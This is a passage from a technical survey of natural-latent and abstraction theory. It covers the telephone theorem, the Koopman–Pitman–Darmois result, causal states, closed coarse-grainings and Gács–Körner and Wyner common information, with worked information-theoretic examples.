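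Suppose each person in the line passes on a single bit and gets it wrong one time in ten. After one step, 0.53 bits of information about the original remain. After two steps 0.32 bits remain, after five 0.08, after ten 0.008, after twenty about 0.0001, and in the limit none. In a sealed box of gas, the layers are snapshots at successive times. Chaos destroys nearly all the detail, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same.

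The conserved quantity may be exact only in the limit, which Wentworth calls a big loophole. Suppose we cut two pieces of string to match an original, each with an independent error of about 1 mm, then throw the original away, cut two copies of each copy, and so on. No length passes exactly from one generation to the next. But the average length in a generation changes less and less as the number of strings doubles, and it still gives the original length to within about 1 mm however long we continue. With only one copy per generation, the error would grow without limit, reaching about 10 mm after 100 generations.

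The string example also shows how the telephone theorem differs from the theorems about natural latents. A natural latent must satisfy both mediation and redundancy for the same observables, as the energy of the gas does. The average mediates between the original string and a late generation. You can work out the average, at least approximately, from any late generation, but not from the original string, because the average includes errors from the first few cuts. Redundancy therefore holds only among the late generations.

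### Objections to the telephone theorem

A commenter on the post offered the "uncharitable summary" that to predict $M_0$ from $M_n$, you need only keep the prediction itself, and that you can't go on losing information forever. The commenter called the first claim tautological but admitted that the proof had not seemed trivial. The summary is accurate and covers everything Wentworth proved.

The theorem also gives no limit on the size of the summary. It holds even for a chain that copies every detail perfectly, where the "summary" is the entire original. But Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that distant parts of most physical systems interact through summaries with far fewer dimensions than the system itself, though he noted at the time that the dimension hadn't been addressed. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the dimension was the whole content of the claim.

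They also argued that most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not in another galaxy, and at the heat death of the universe it won't matter anywhere. It would therefore count as noise in a theorem about the infinite limit.

The commenter raised a subtler problem about direction. The theorem concerns what you can learn about the toaster from a distant layer. A concept of the toaster should instead be a summary of the toaster that helps you predict many distant things, and the theorem doesn't imply that a small summary of this kind exists.

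Another reader pointed out that lost information can come back, since someone who mishears a message can ask for it again, perhaps a month later. This is consistent with the theorem, because the speaker's memory carried the information in the meantime and so belongs in the layers. But it does show that the choice of layers matters, since different nested boundaries can give different summaries. One advantage of Wentworth's later definitions in terms of redundancy is that they need a list of variables but no sequence of boundaries.

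### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman had studied the size of summaries in the 1930s. For coin flips, one count is enough however many flips there are. For measurements that follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, two numbers are enough, the mean and variance of the sample. The three men showed independently that such cases are rare. Suppose the data are independent draws from one distribution, and the range of possible values doesn't depend on the parameter. Then a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as the data grow exists only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family:

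$$P(x \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, h(x)\, e^{f(\theta)\cdot g(x)}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is a short list of features of a data point, $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the sufficient statistic is the sum of $g(x)$ over the data. For a coin, $g(x)$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and for the normal distribution, $g(x)$ is the pair $(x, x^2)$.

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, isn't an exponential family. Even if only its center is unknown, no sufficient statistic is shorter than the sorted list of all the data. *Sufficient statistic paradox* reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis called the general situation a paradox, because modern statisticians work with far richer classes of distribution than exponential families. The theorem also has to require that the statistic be reasonably smooth. Otherwise, as a reader of Wentworth's posts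 objected, a one-dimensional statistic could hold many real numbers by interleaving their digits.

Patches of a gear aren't independent draws from one distribution, so Wentworth generalized the theorem to variables that each interact directly with only a few others. If $D$ numbers can summarize all the information the variables contain about $\Theta$, most of the variables must fit the exponential form. When the variables are independent given $\Theta$ but have different distributions, there are at most $D$ exceptions. When each variable has at most $k$ neighbors in the network, there are fewer than $k^2D$ exceptions. For example, if a million variables have six neighbors each and ten numbers summarize them, fewer than 360 of the variables can be exceptions.

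The proof again starts from the minimal sufficient statistic. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the data under $\theta$ and their probability under some reference value. If the variables are independent given $\theta$, this logarithm is a sum with one term for each variable. The $D$ summary numbers have to determine the whole sum for every $\theta$. They couldn't if the terms could vary in more than $D$ independent directions, so apart from the exceptions the terms must share $D$ directions, which is the exponential form. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a formal proof, with some regularity conditions still to be clarified, and extended the theorem to networks without arrows.

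Wentworth wanted this result for practical reasons. If 100 patches of wood in a chair each have ten possible states, a full table of their joint states would have $10^{100}$ entries. An exponential family lets you store the features and a few weights instead.

### The missing link to maximum entropy

Exponential families also appear when you know only the averages of certain features and otherwise assume as little as possible. Among all distributions with those averages, the one with the highest entropy has the exponential form. Physicists use this to describe a gas whose average energy they know. In 2022 Wentworth gave heuristic arguments that once you know a system's natural abstractions, its detailed state also follows a maximum-entropy distribution.

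He planned to combine the generalized theorem with the procedure that redraws variables one at a time. The information that survives the redrawing would serve as the summary, and the starting state $X^0$ would serve as the parameter. But the theorem would apply only if the summary was short and the distribution of the final state given $X^0$ factored over the same sparse network as the original system.

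Wentworth mentioned a proof in his 2022 research plan, but it was wrong because its argument that the distribution breaks up in this way failed. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he now thought there was an 80% chance that the maximum-entropy statement itself was false. The generalized theorem doesn't depend on that statement and still holds, but its relevance to natural abstractions became unclear. Wentworth and Lorell don't use it in their 2025 paper.

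### Soares's review and Wentworth's reply

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a review of Wentworth's research in March 2023, twelve days after Chan, Lang and Jenner's article. He shared Wentworth's hope and had once worked toward it. He gave the example of predicting the velocity, a long time from now, of a single numbered particle in a box of gas. If you can't simulate the whole box exactly, the best prediction you can make, even if you are a superintelligence, is the standard distribution of velocities for a gas of that energy. Soares wanted to know whether concepts such as "window" resemble energy in this respect, and he didn't think Wentworth's theorems helped much to answer that.

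The only claim he refuted outright was about markets, but he also tried to reduce the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem to something simpler. In his view, the exponential form is little more than what it means to have a short summary of how the data bear on $\Theta$. The theorem assumes such a summary exists, but the interesting question is why the world contains such summaries.

Wentworth first replied that a small $\Theta$ should be enough. Soares disagreed, and the Cauchy distribution is a counterexample. Its unknown center is a single number, yet the shortest summary of the data is the whole sorted list. Wentworth conceded that he had been confusing the size of $\Theta$ with the size of the summary, and that this left a big gap in the theorems. Soares slightly undervalued the mathematics, since deriving the exponential form from a short summary takes real work. But he was right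 that Wentworth needed a reason to expect short summaries, which the theorem doesn't provide.

Soares also examined a theorem about redundant information in an infinite collection of variables. He found an example in which the mutual information at infinity differed from the limit of its values in finite systems. Real systems have finitely many variables, so the theorem might not hold even approximately for them, even when they are large.

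In the comments, Wentworth said that their discussions took place when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied, but he doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. Another commenter, who regularly asked Wentworth about his progress, had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as a search for reasonable definitions. Soares answered that Wentworth had given him similar caveats but had still oversold the results.

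The 2025 theorems cover the finite case, but they don't fill the gap that Soares found in the argument about short summaries, because they only show what follows if a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell argue separately for each example, including the gas and the die, that one exists.

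## Causal states in computational mechanics

If you treat the whole past of a time series as one observable and its whole future as the other, the causal state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states in 1989, in a theory they named computational mechanics. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes this theory as the inverse of statistical mechanics. Statistical mechanics derives large-scale behavior from small-scale laws, whereas computational mechanics works back from a series of observations to the smallest model that could have produced it.

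### When two pasts count as the same

Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim \overleftarrow{x}' \iff P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}').$$

Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. After a 1, it tosses a fair coin to choose the next symbol, and after a 0 it always prints a 1. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so the infinitely many possible pasts fall into two causal states, "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1". This is called the golden mean process because the number of allowed sequences grows by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, with each extra symbol. A series of independent coin tosses has a single causal state, because past tosses don't help predict future ones.

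The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so once you know the state you can update it with each new symbol without rereading earlier ones. Crutchfield calls the states and their transition probabilities an epsilon-machine. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) acknowledge in *Computational Mechanics* that, despite the name "causal state", causality enters the theory only in "an extremely weak sense", as one kind of event regularly following another.

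### Why the causal states are optimal and unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the best possible summary of the past by comparing them with every other way of sorting pasts into groups. The result had seemed evident for ten years, but nobody had published a full proof.

No other function of a process's past predicts its future better than the causal state does. Like any minimal sufficient statistic, the causal state is a function of every rival that predicts equally well, so no such rival has lower entropy. A rival with the same entropy can differ from the causal state only in its labels and in how it classifies pasts that have probability zero.

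Two observers who predict the same series as well as possible, with as little memory as possible, will therefore arrive at the same states. This holds only if they know the exact probabilities and the series is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time. They must also predict futures of every length, since predicting only the next few symbols may require fewer states.

### Stored and shared information

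The entropy of the causal state is the statistical complexity, $C = H(S)$. It measures how much an optimal predictor has to remember. The mutual information between the past and the future is the excess entropy, $E$. Since the causal state preserves everything the past reveals about the future,

$$E = I(S; \overrightarrow{X}) = C - H(S \mid \overrightarrow{X}).$$

The excess entropy therefore can't exceed the statistical complexity, and the two are equal only if the future determines the state. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) studies the difference, $\chi = C - E$, which it calls the crypticity.

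The causal state's only error as a latent is its redundancy error, which equals the crypticity. So an exact natural latent between past and future exists if and only if the crypticity is zero, and that latent is then the causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield had this condition in 1999, but they used it to warn against treating excess entropy as a measure of how much a process remembers.

### Strict alternation, the golden mean and the Even Process

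In a series that alternates between 0 and 1, the causal state is the phase, which has an entropy of 1 bit because the two phases are equally likely. The past and future share this bit, so the phase is an exact natural latent. It remains one even if each symbol is treated as a separate observable, since any symbol reveals the phase if its position is known. A series that repeats with period $p$ has a statistical complexity and an excess entropy of $\log_2 p$ bits each.

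In the golden mean process, two thirds of the symbols are 1s, so the causal state has an entropy of about 0.918 bits. The next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty after a 1 and none after a 0, for an average of 0.667 bits. Its entropy is 0.918 bits when the last symbol is unknown, so the past and future share only 0.252 bits.

The missing 0.667 bits are the uncertainty that remains when you infer the state from the future. If the next symbol is a 0, the last one must have been a 1. But if the next symbol is a 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the last one is equally likely to have been either. The causal state is therefore not a natural latent. A constant does better, because its only error is the 0.252 bits it leaves unexplained.

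The Even Process, another standard example, shows that randomness alone doesn't cause this failure. It also prints 0s and 1s, but its runs of 1s always have an even length. After an even number of 1s since the last 0, it prints 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after an odd number it must print another 1. Its causal state is whether that number is even or odd. You can find this from the past by counting the 1s back to the last 0, or from the future by counting the 1s before the next 0, since the two counts must add up to an even number. The state is therefore an exact natural latent, although the Even Process has the same statistical complexity as the golden mean process and is just as unpredictable from one symbol to the next.

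| Process | Bits in the causal state | Bits shared by past and future | Bits of the state unknown given the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses of a biased coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Golden mean | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Even Process | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

Mahoney and colleagues also classify processes by the smallest number of steps k for which the full sequence of symbols from now on determines the state k steps ahead. In the golden mean process, k is 1, because the next symbol identifies the next state. Some processes with finitely many states have no such k.

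### Do natural latents generalize causal states?

Every process has causal states, but only processes with zero crypticity have an exact natural latent between past and future. For this pair of observables, exact natural latents are therefore a special case of causal states. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who works on AI alignment, has remarked that natural latents are generalizations of causal states. This is right in some ways, because natural latents don't need a direction of time, can involve any number of observables, and allow errors. But a generalization should include the original as a special case, and the causal state of the golden mean process is not a natural latent.

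Gietelink Oldenziel also tried to extend the construction to several variables by merging joint outcomes that give the same prediction for each variable from the others, but he acknowledged that this also fails in general. In a typical joint distribution, no two outcomes give the same predictions, so nothing is merged and the construction returns the full data, which you can't work out from only part of it.

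The golden mean process also shows what redundancy adds to mediation when two agents model the same series. Suppose Alice models it forward in time and Bob models it backward. Alice's minimal state is the last symbol before the present, and Bob's is the first symbol after it. Each state mediates exactly between past and future and has 0.918 bits of entropy, but their mutual information is only 0.252 bits. Although Alice and Bob agree on every probability and store no unnecessary information, neither can recover the other's state from their own.

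Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem limits how bad this can get. If Bob's latent $\Lambda$ is any exact mediator between past and future, putting the causal state's errors into the theorem gives

$$H(S \mid \Lambda) \le \chi.$$

Bob reaches this limit if he uses the entire future as his latent. Crypticity is therefore the worst-case error in translating Alice's causal state into another latent that explains the same dependence. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems don't imply this, because they cover only rivals that are functions of the past.

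### Causal states spread over space

The original theory treats a process as a single time series. Shalizi later extended it to fields, such as a grid of cells that influence their neighbors. Each point in space and time has a past light cone, which contains everything that could have influenced it, and a future light cone, which contains everything it could influence. Two past light cones have the same local causal state if they give the same distribution over the future light cone. The result is a new field with one local causal state at every point.

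A local causal state may carry no information about distant points. For example, suppose each lamp in a row is left permanently on or off by its own coin toss, and the lamps don't affect each other. Each lamp's local causal state is 1 bit, but the lamps share no information, so the natural latent across the row is a constant. If a single toss had set all the lamps, every local state would be the same bit, and that bit would be the natural latent. Shalizi's construction finds the information that matters locally for prediction, but you would still have to check whether different places share it.

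Shalizi also conjectured that the local causal states form a Markov field, in which each state is independent of distant ones once you know its neighbors. If so, and if every combination of states has positive probability, a standard theorem implies that their joint distribution has an exponential form. This would resemble the connection between natural abstractions and maximum entropy that Wentworth tried and failed to prove.

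### Levels that predict themselves

Causal states summarize a process so that everything about it can be predicted. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask instead when the future of a coarse-graining, a description with fewer variables, can be predicted from the coarse-graining alone. Their model is software, where the result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b, not on the state of particular electrons.

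Let $X_t$ be the detailed state and $Z_t = f(X_t)$ the coarse one. The coarse level is informationally closed if

$$I(\overleftarrow{X}; \overrightarrow{Z} \mid \overleftarrow{Z}) = 0,$$

so that once you know the coarse past, the detailed past adds nothing to your prediction of the coarse future. Their second criterion, causal closure, compares two sets of causal states for predicting $Z$, one built from the detailed past and one from the coarse past, and requires them to match. This sounds stricter, but Rosas and colleagues proved that the two criteria are equivalent.

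In the Ehrenfest model, $n$ gas molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step you pick a molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability $q$. If the first chamber holds $z$ molecules, the count falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. These probabilities depend only on $z$, not on which molecules are in the chamber, so the count is closed. With 40 molecules, you can simulate the count exactly using its 41 possible values instead of about a trillion arrangements.

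But the count is not a natural latent for the arrangements at successive steps. A natural latent has to account for everything its observables share, and the count only predicts its own future, which is all a closed level has to do. If $q$ is one half and the gas is in equilibrium, two successive arrangements of 40 molecules share about 36 bits of information, because at most one molecule moves. The count accounts for only about 2 of those bits. It also fails redundancy, since the next arrangement leaves about 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the current count.

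A conserved quantity can be closed without being a natural abstraction. Rosas and colleagues consider a ring of binary cells in which each cell's new value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbors. Whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes, so this parity is closed, and you can compute it from the ring's state at any time. But in a ring of ten cells, each state determines the next and the two share 10 bits of information, and the parity accounts for only one of them.

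A system can also have many closed levels. If a walker wanders through a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, the walker's exact node, its community and the size of its community can all be closed. A constant and any stream of pure noise that accompanies the system are closed too. Rosas and colleagues deal with noise by comparing the levels' epsilon-machines, since pure noise has the same one-state machine as a constant. An exact natural latent, by contrast, is unique up to relabeling.

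Their weaker criterion, computational closure, requires only that the coarse level's causal states be a function of the detailed ones. For example, suppose a four-state chain moves from state 1 or 3 to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from state 2 or 4 to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 are labeled A, and states 3 and 4 are labeled B. Someone who sees only the letters sees a sequence of fair coin tosses, which has a single causal state and so is trivially computationally closed. But the letters aren't informationally closed, because someone who sees the state numbers can predict each next letter with certainty. If the coarse state depends only on the current detailed state, informational closure does imply computational closure.

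Most coarse-grainings are not closed, and discarding detail can make prediction harder. Rosas and colleagues give a three-state chain that has only two causal states. If you merge two of the chain's states, the resulting process has infinitely many causal states, because the longer the process stays in the merged state, the more you learn about which of the two original states it is in.

The later paper *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) proposes that symmetries explain why closed levels exist. If a symmetry leaves the transition probabilities of a memoryless process unchanged, merging all the states it exchanges gives a closed level. In the Ehrenfest model, the symmetry is swapping molecules, and merging the arrangements it exchanges leaves only the count. Smaller groups of symmetries give finer levels, so the symmetries generate a hierarchy. This partly answers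 Soares's question about why the world contains short summaries, although the Ehrenfest count shows that a summary produced by symmetry needn't be a natural latent.

Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, which settle into whichever stored pattern their starting state most resembles. He stored the letters G, J and R, in every rotation and reflection, in networks of 400 neurons. One of the levels predicted from symmetry records the letter but not its orientation. Such levels predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random coarse-grainings of the same size did.

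He also proved that an observer can update beliefs about a coarse level using only coarse measurements, if the measurements respect the same symmetries as the process. For example, someone with a noisy reading of each molecule's chamber, equally reliable for every molecule, can estimate the count from the number of readings for each chamber, without modeling individual molecules. This gives an observer a reason to use the levels that the world's symmetries create, but the proof concerns a single observer who already has the right model of the process.

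## Common information: what two variables share

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) illustrates what it means for two variables to share something with a photograph of an airplane and a picture of a unicorn, which may have nothing in common except the blue sky behind them. Mutual information measures how many bits two variables share, but it doesn't provide a variable, such as a description of the sky, that holds those bits. In the 1970s information theorists proposed two such variables. One is the largest variable that can be computed from either of the two alone, and the other is the simplest variable that explains all the dependence between them. The first corresponds to redundancy and the second to mediation, which makes common information the closest precursor of natural latents.

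### What both sides can compute

Suppose Alice sees only $X_1$ and Bob sees only $X_2$. Each computes something from their own observation, and the two results must always match. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner measured the most they can get this way:

$$K = \max H(f_1(X_1)) \quad \text{such that} \quad f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \text{ with probability 1.}$$

The best choice is the block label $V$ in the table of joint probabilities. Alice's function gives the same value to all possible cells in a row, because they have the same $X_1$, and Bob's function does the same for columns. Any two cells in a block are connected by steps along rows and columns, so the value is constant within a block. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information*, a 2015 cryptography paper, states that $V$ is unique up to relabeling and that every other common function is a function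 of it. This is slightly stronger than Wentworth and Lorell's version, in which a natural latent, if one exists, is the largest redundant latent, whereas $V$ always exists, though it may be a constant.

K is very sensitive to noise. If Alice and Bob see the same fair bit, K and the mutual information are both 1 bit. If a fresh coin toss replaces Bob's copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but K falls to zero because the table now has a single block.

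*Common information is far less than mutual information*, by Gács and Körner, proves that Alice and Bob can still agree on only K bits per pair even if they collect many independent pairs and accept a small chance of a mismatch. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that if Alice sends coin tosses over a line that flips one bit in ten, and she and Bob each compute a fair bit from their own end, those bits agree at most 90% of the time. They can reach that limit using only the first toss, and sending more tosses doesn't raise it.

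Carol's batches of flips differ from the noisy line, where each toss is new and has new noise. All of her flips come from one coin, so there is a lasting cause to estimate, and longer batches make the median more reliable.

Robert Aumann's theory of common knowledge uses the same object as K. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* gives an example with four possible states of the world. In state 2, Alice can see that the state is 2, and Bob can see only that it is 1 or 2, so both know that it is 1 or 2. But Bob can't rule out state 1, where Alice would be unable to tell 1 from 4, so he doesn't know that Alice knows the state is 1 or 2. Something is common knowledge if each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Here the only common knowledge is whether the state is 3, which is also the block label. An exactly redundant latent is one whose value is common knowledge,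 which is a much stronger requirement than both people knowing it.

### The simplest complete explanation

Aaron Wyner considered K on the first page of his 1975 paper, which Tan (2021), in *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*, reproduces. He called it a possible approach "which, it turns out, does not work". He asked instead for the simplest variable $W$ that accounts for all the dependence:

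$$C = \min I(X_1, X_2; W) \quad \text{such that} \quad I(X_1; X_2 \mid W) = 0.$$

$W$ must mediate between the observables with zero error. Wyner measured the simplicity of $W$ by how much it reveals about the observables, so unrelated randomness in $W$ doesn't make it less simple by this measure.

For the line that flips one bit in ten, the best $W$ is a hidden fair bit. Alice's bit and Bob's bit are both noisy copies of it, each flipped independently with probability $a = (1-\sqrt{0.8})/2$, or about 5.3%. The two copies then differ with probability $2a(1-a) = 0.1$, as they should. Writing $h(p)$ for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, Wyner proved that

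$$C = 1 + h(0.1) - 2h(a) \approx 0.873 \text{ bits.}$$

So Alice and Bob can extract nothing, they share 0.531 bits, and it takes 0.873 bits to explain why they share them.

C also has a practical meaning, which makes it less strange that an explanation can need more bits than the thing it explains. Suppose a sender must describe a long run of pairs to two receivers, one who wants only the values of $X_1$ and one who wants only those of $X_2$. The sender can use one message that goes to both and a private message for each. For the noisy line, the shortest possible total is 1.469 bits per pair. Reaching this total requires a common message of at least 0.873 bits per pair. At that minimum, each private message has 0.298 bits per pair. If the common message had only 0.531 bits per pair, the private messages would have to repeat some information.

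Yu and Tan credit Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner with showing that, in the same setup, K is the length of the longest common message the sender can use if neither receiver gets more bits than their own variable requires. K is zero for the noisy line.

### Why K ≤ I ≤ C

Alice can compute the block label $V$, so adding it to $X_1$ changes nothing, and Bob can compute it too, so $I(V;X_2) = H(V) = K$. Writing I for the mutual information,

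$$I(X_1;X_2) = I(X_1,V;X_2) = I(V;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid V) = K + I(X_1;X_2 \mid V).$$

This proves that K ≤ I. The gap between them is the mediation error of $V$.

For the other inequality, let $W$ be any exact mediator. Then

$$I(X_1,X_2;W) \ge I(X_1;W) \ge I(X_1;X_2).$$

For any exact mediator $W$ between $X_1$ and $X_2$, the two variables together carry at least as much information about $W$ as $X_1$ does alone, and $X_1$ carries at least as much information about $W$ as about $X_2$. The mutual information $I$ is therefore at most the common information $C$.

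An exact natural latent exists if and only if all three quantities are equal. If $\Lambda$ is an exact natural latent, its entropy is at most K because it is redundant, and at least C because it mediates. So C ≤ K, and since K ≤ I ≤ C, all three are equal. Conversely, if K = I, then the mediation error of $V$ is zero, so $V$ is an exact natural latent.

| Pair of observables | Both can compute (K) | Shared (I) | Needed to explain (C) |
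|---|---|---|---|
| The same fair bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same bit with 1% noise | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| A bit flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| A bit erased half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Past and future of the Even Process | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Past and future of the golden mean process | 0 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Normal variables with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

In the second row, C barely changes while K drops sharply. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) shows more generally that C changes continuously with the distribution but K does not.

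*Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that replacing each observable with a sufficient statistic changes neither K nor C, so you can work out the golden mean row by hand. The past reduces to the last symbol and the future to the next one, and the pairs 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely. The simplest mediator is a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, the last symbol is 1, and the next is 0 with probability 2/3. If it lands tails, the next symbol is 1, and the last is 0 with probability 2/3. The coin carries only 0.667 bits about the symbols, compared with 0.918 for the causal state, so a hidden variable can be a simpler mediator.

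*The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) generalizes C from two variables to N, and it credits Tyagi, Narayan and Gupta with doing the same for K.

The exact case is rare in nature but easy to build in a laboratory. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to find the common part of paired images of simple 3D scenes. The two images in each pair had the same object shape, scale and viewing angle, but independent colors for the floor, wall and object. The network had some internal variables for what the images had in common and others for what was unique to each, and it was penalized whenever the two images implied different values for the common ones. After training, the common variables contained 1.98 of the 2 bits needed to specify the shape, 2.73 of the 3 bits for the scale and 3.83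 of the 3.9 bits for the angle, and essentially nothing about the colors.

In these images the shared factors are an exact natural latent, because you can read them from either image and everything else is independent. The experiment shows that a network can find such a latent from raw pixels when one exists and the training objective rewards finding it. It doesn't show that a network would do so under an ordinary objective.

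### How much of Theorem 1 was already known

The condition for an exact natural latent dates to 1973, when Gács and Körner proved that the common information K reaches the mutual information I only if the two variables are independent within each block. This is the same as Wentworth and Lorell's condition that a deterministic constraint account for all the dependence between the variables.

A related result covers latents that involve randomness. Suppose $\Lambda$ satisfies the weaker, stochastic form of redundancy exactly, so that once you know either observable, the other adds nothing about $\Lambda$. Then the distribution of $\Lambda$ is the same in every possible cell of a row, and the same in every possible cell of a column. Because steps along rows and columns connect all the possible cells in a block, the distribution is the same throughout the block. So once you know the block label,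 $\Lambda$ adds nothing about the observables. Information theorists call this the double Markov lemma, and it is an exercise in Imre Csiszár and Körner's textbook. *Sufficient Algebras for Conditional Double Markovity* (Hayashi and Zhao, 2026) extends it to quantum states.

Theorem 1 says that any mediator determines any redundant latent, up to an error of $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$. The exact version is close to immediate from the definitions of K and C. The version with errors might look like the new part, but it is also very near the surface of the older literature. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, considers a variable $Z$ that Alice and Bob can each nearly determine, and uses the following inequality without comment, in slightly different notation:

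$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid Z) \le I(X_1;X_2) + H(Z \mid X_1) + H(Z \mid X_2) - H(Z).$$

The left-hand side can't be negative, so $H(Z)$ is at most the sum of the other three terms on the right. Now apply this separately for each value of a mediator $\Lambda$ and take the average. Knowing $\Lambda$ can only reduce the uncertainty about $Z$, which gives

$$H(Z \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(Z \mid X_1) + H(Z \mid X_2).$$

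This is Theorem 1 with its full error bound, two short steps from a line that Csirmaz didn't bother to number.

Wentworth and Lorell ask a different question. In Gács and Körner's problem, Alice and Bob look at different data and want to write down the same value, whereas in Wentworth and Lorell's they agree about all the data but explain it with different hidden variables. By Theorem 2, only a natural latent guarantees translation into every such explanation. An information theorist in 1975 could easily have found the proof, which takes a few lines, but would have had little reason to look for it.

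### A sum rule for the errors

Exact natural latents are so fragile that it is more useful to ask how small the errors can be at the same time. *Gaussian Natural Latents*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts, studies this question using K and C. It uses the weaker redundancy condition, whose two errors are $I(X_1;\Lambda \mid X_2)$ and $I(X_2;\Lambda \mid X_1)$.

These errors obey an identity that holds for every latent and every distribution. To derive it, start with what both observables together reveal about $\Lambda$, and subtract what Bob's reveals alone:

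$$I(X_1;\Lambda \mid X_2) = I(X_1,X_2;\Lambda) - I(X_2;\Lambda).$$

Next, expand what $\Lambda$ and $X_1$ together reveal about $X_2$ in both possible orders:

$$I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_2;\Lambda \mid X_1) = I(X_2;\Lambda) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Solve this for the second redundancy error and add it to the first. The term $I(X_2;\Lambda)$ cancels, and what remains is the sum rule:

$$I(X_1;\Lambda \mid X_2) + I(X_2;\Lambda \mid X_1) = I(X_1,X_2;\Lambda) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

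The total redundancy error is the number of bits by which the latent exceeds the shared information, plus the number of shared bits it leaves unexplained.

If mediation is exact, the last term is zero and the latent must carry at least C bits, so the smallest possible total redundancy error is C − I. If redundancy is exact instead, the double Markov lemma limits the latent to K bits, so the smallest possible mediation error is I − K. These two minimum errors are the gaps in the inequality.

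For the line that flips one bit in ten, C − I is 0.342 bits, or 0.171 for each side. The table compares Wyner's hidden bit with two simpler latents under both the weaker redundancy condition and the strict one from Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper.

| Latent | Mediation error | Weaker redundancy errors | Strict redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| The bit Alice sent | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0 and 0.469 |
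| Wyner's hidden bit | 0 | 0.171 and 0.171 | 0.298 and 0.298 |

The hidden bit has the smallest total error under the weaker condition, at 0.342 bits, but the largest under the strict one, at 0.596 bits. The strict error is so large because neither Alice nor Bob can be sure of the bit's value, even though each knows nearly as much about it as they would together.

The introduction to the series says that, as far as its author can tell, nobody had previously connected the trade-off between these errors to Wyner's common information. That may be true of writing about natural latents, but cryptographers had been there. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2010), in *Assisted Common Information with Applications to Secure Two-Party Computation*, defined a three-dimensional region that generalizes K and includes C as a special case. In a later version they named it the region of tension. As Csirmaz presents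 it, the region is the set of all triples

$$\big(I(X_1;\Lambda \mid X_2),\; I(X_2;\Lambda \mid X_1),\; I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)\big)$$

that you can get by varying $\Lambda$. These are the two weaker redundancy errors and the mediation error. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran wanted to know how efficiently two people can turn one pair of correlated variables into another without either learning too much about the other's result.

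An exact natural latent exists when the region contains the origin. By Csirmaz's version of the Gács–Körner theorem, this happens only in the block case for variables with finitely many values, and otherwise the whole region lies some positive distance from the origin. Every such pair without an exact natural latent therefore has a positive minimum error, although it may be tiny. Wentworth and Lorell had already reached the same region through their work on natural latents. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, they described a "whole pareto surface" of possible errors but found it too awkward to compute.

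### Normal variables and the half-bit floor

Computing the surface is hard in general. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) reports that no formula for the trade-off is known even for a flipped bit. But a formula is known for jointly normal (Gaussian) variables, and the series builds on it.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a thermometer in the same room, with independent errors, and their readings have correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 1. No function of Alice's reading always matches a function of Bob's, apart from a constant. Witsenhausen's criterion shows this, because K is above zero only if some function of one variable correlates perfectly with some function of the other, and for normal variables no pair of functions does better than $\rho$. So K = 0. The other two quantities are

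$$I = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad C = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

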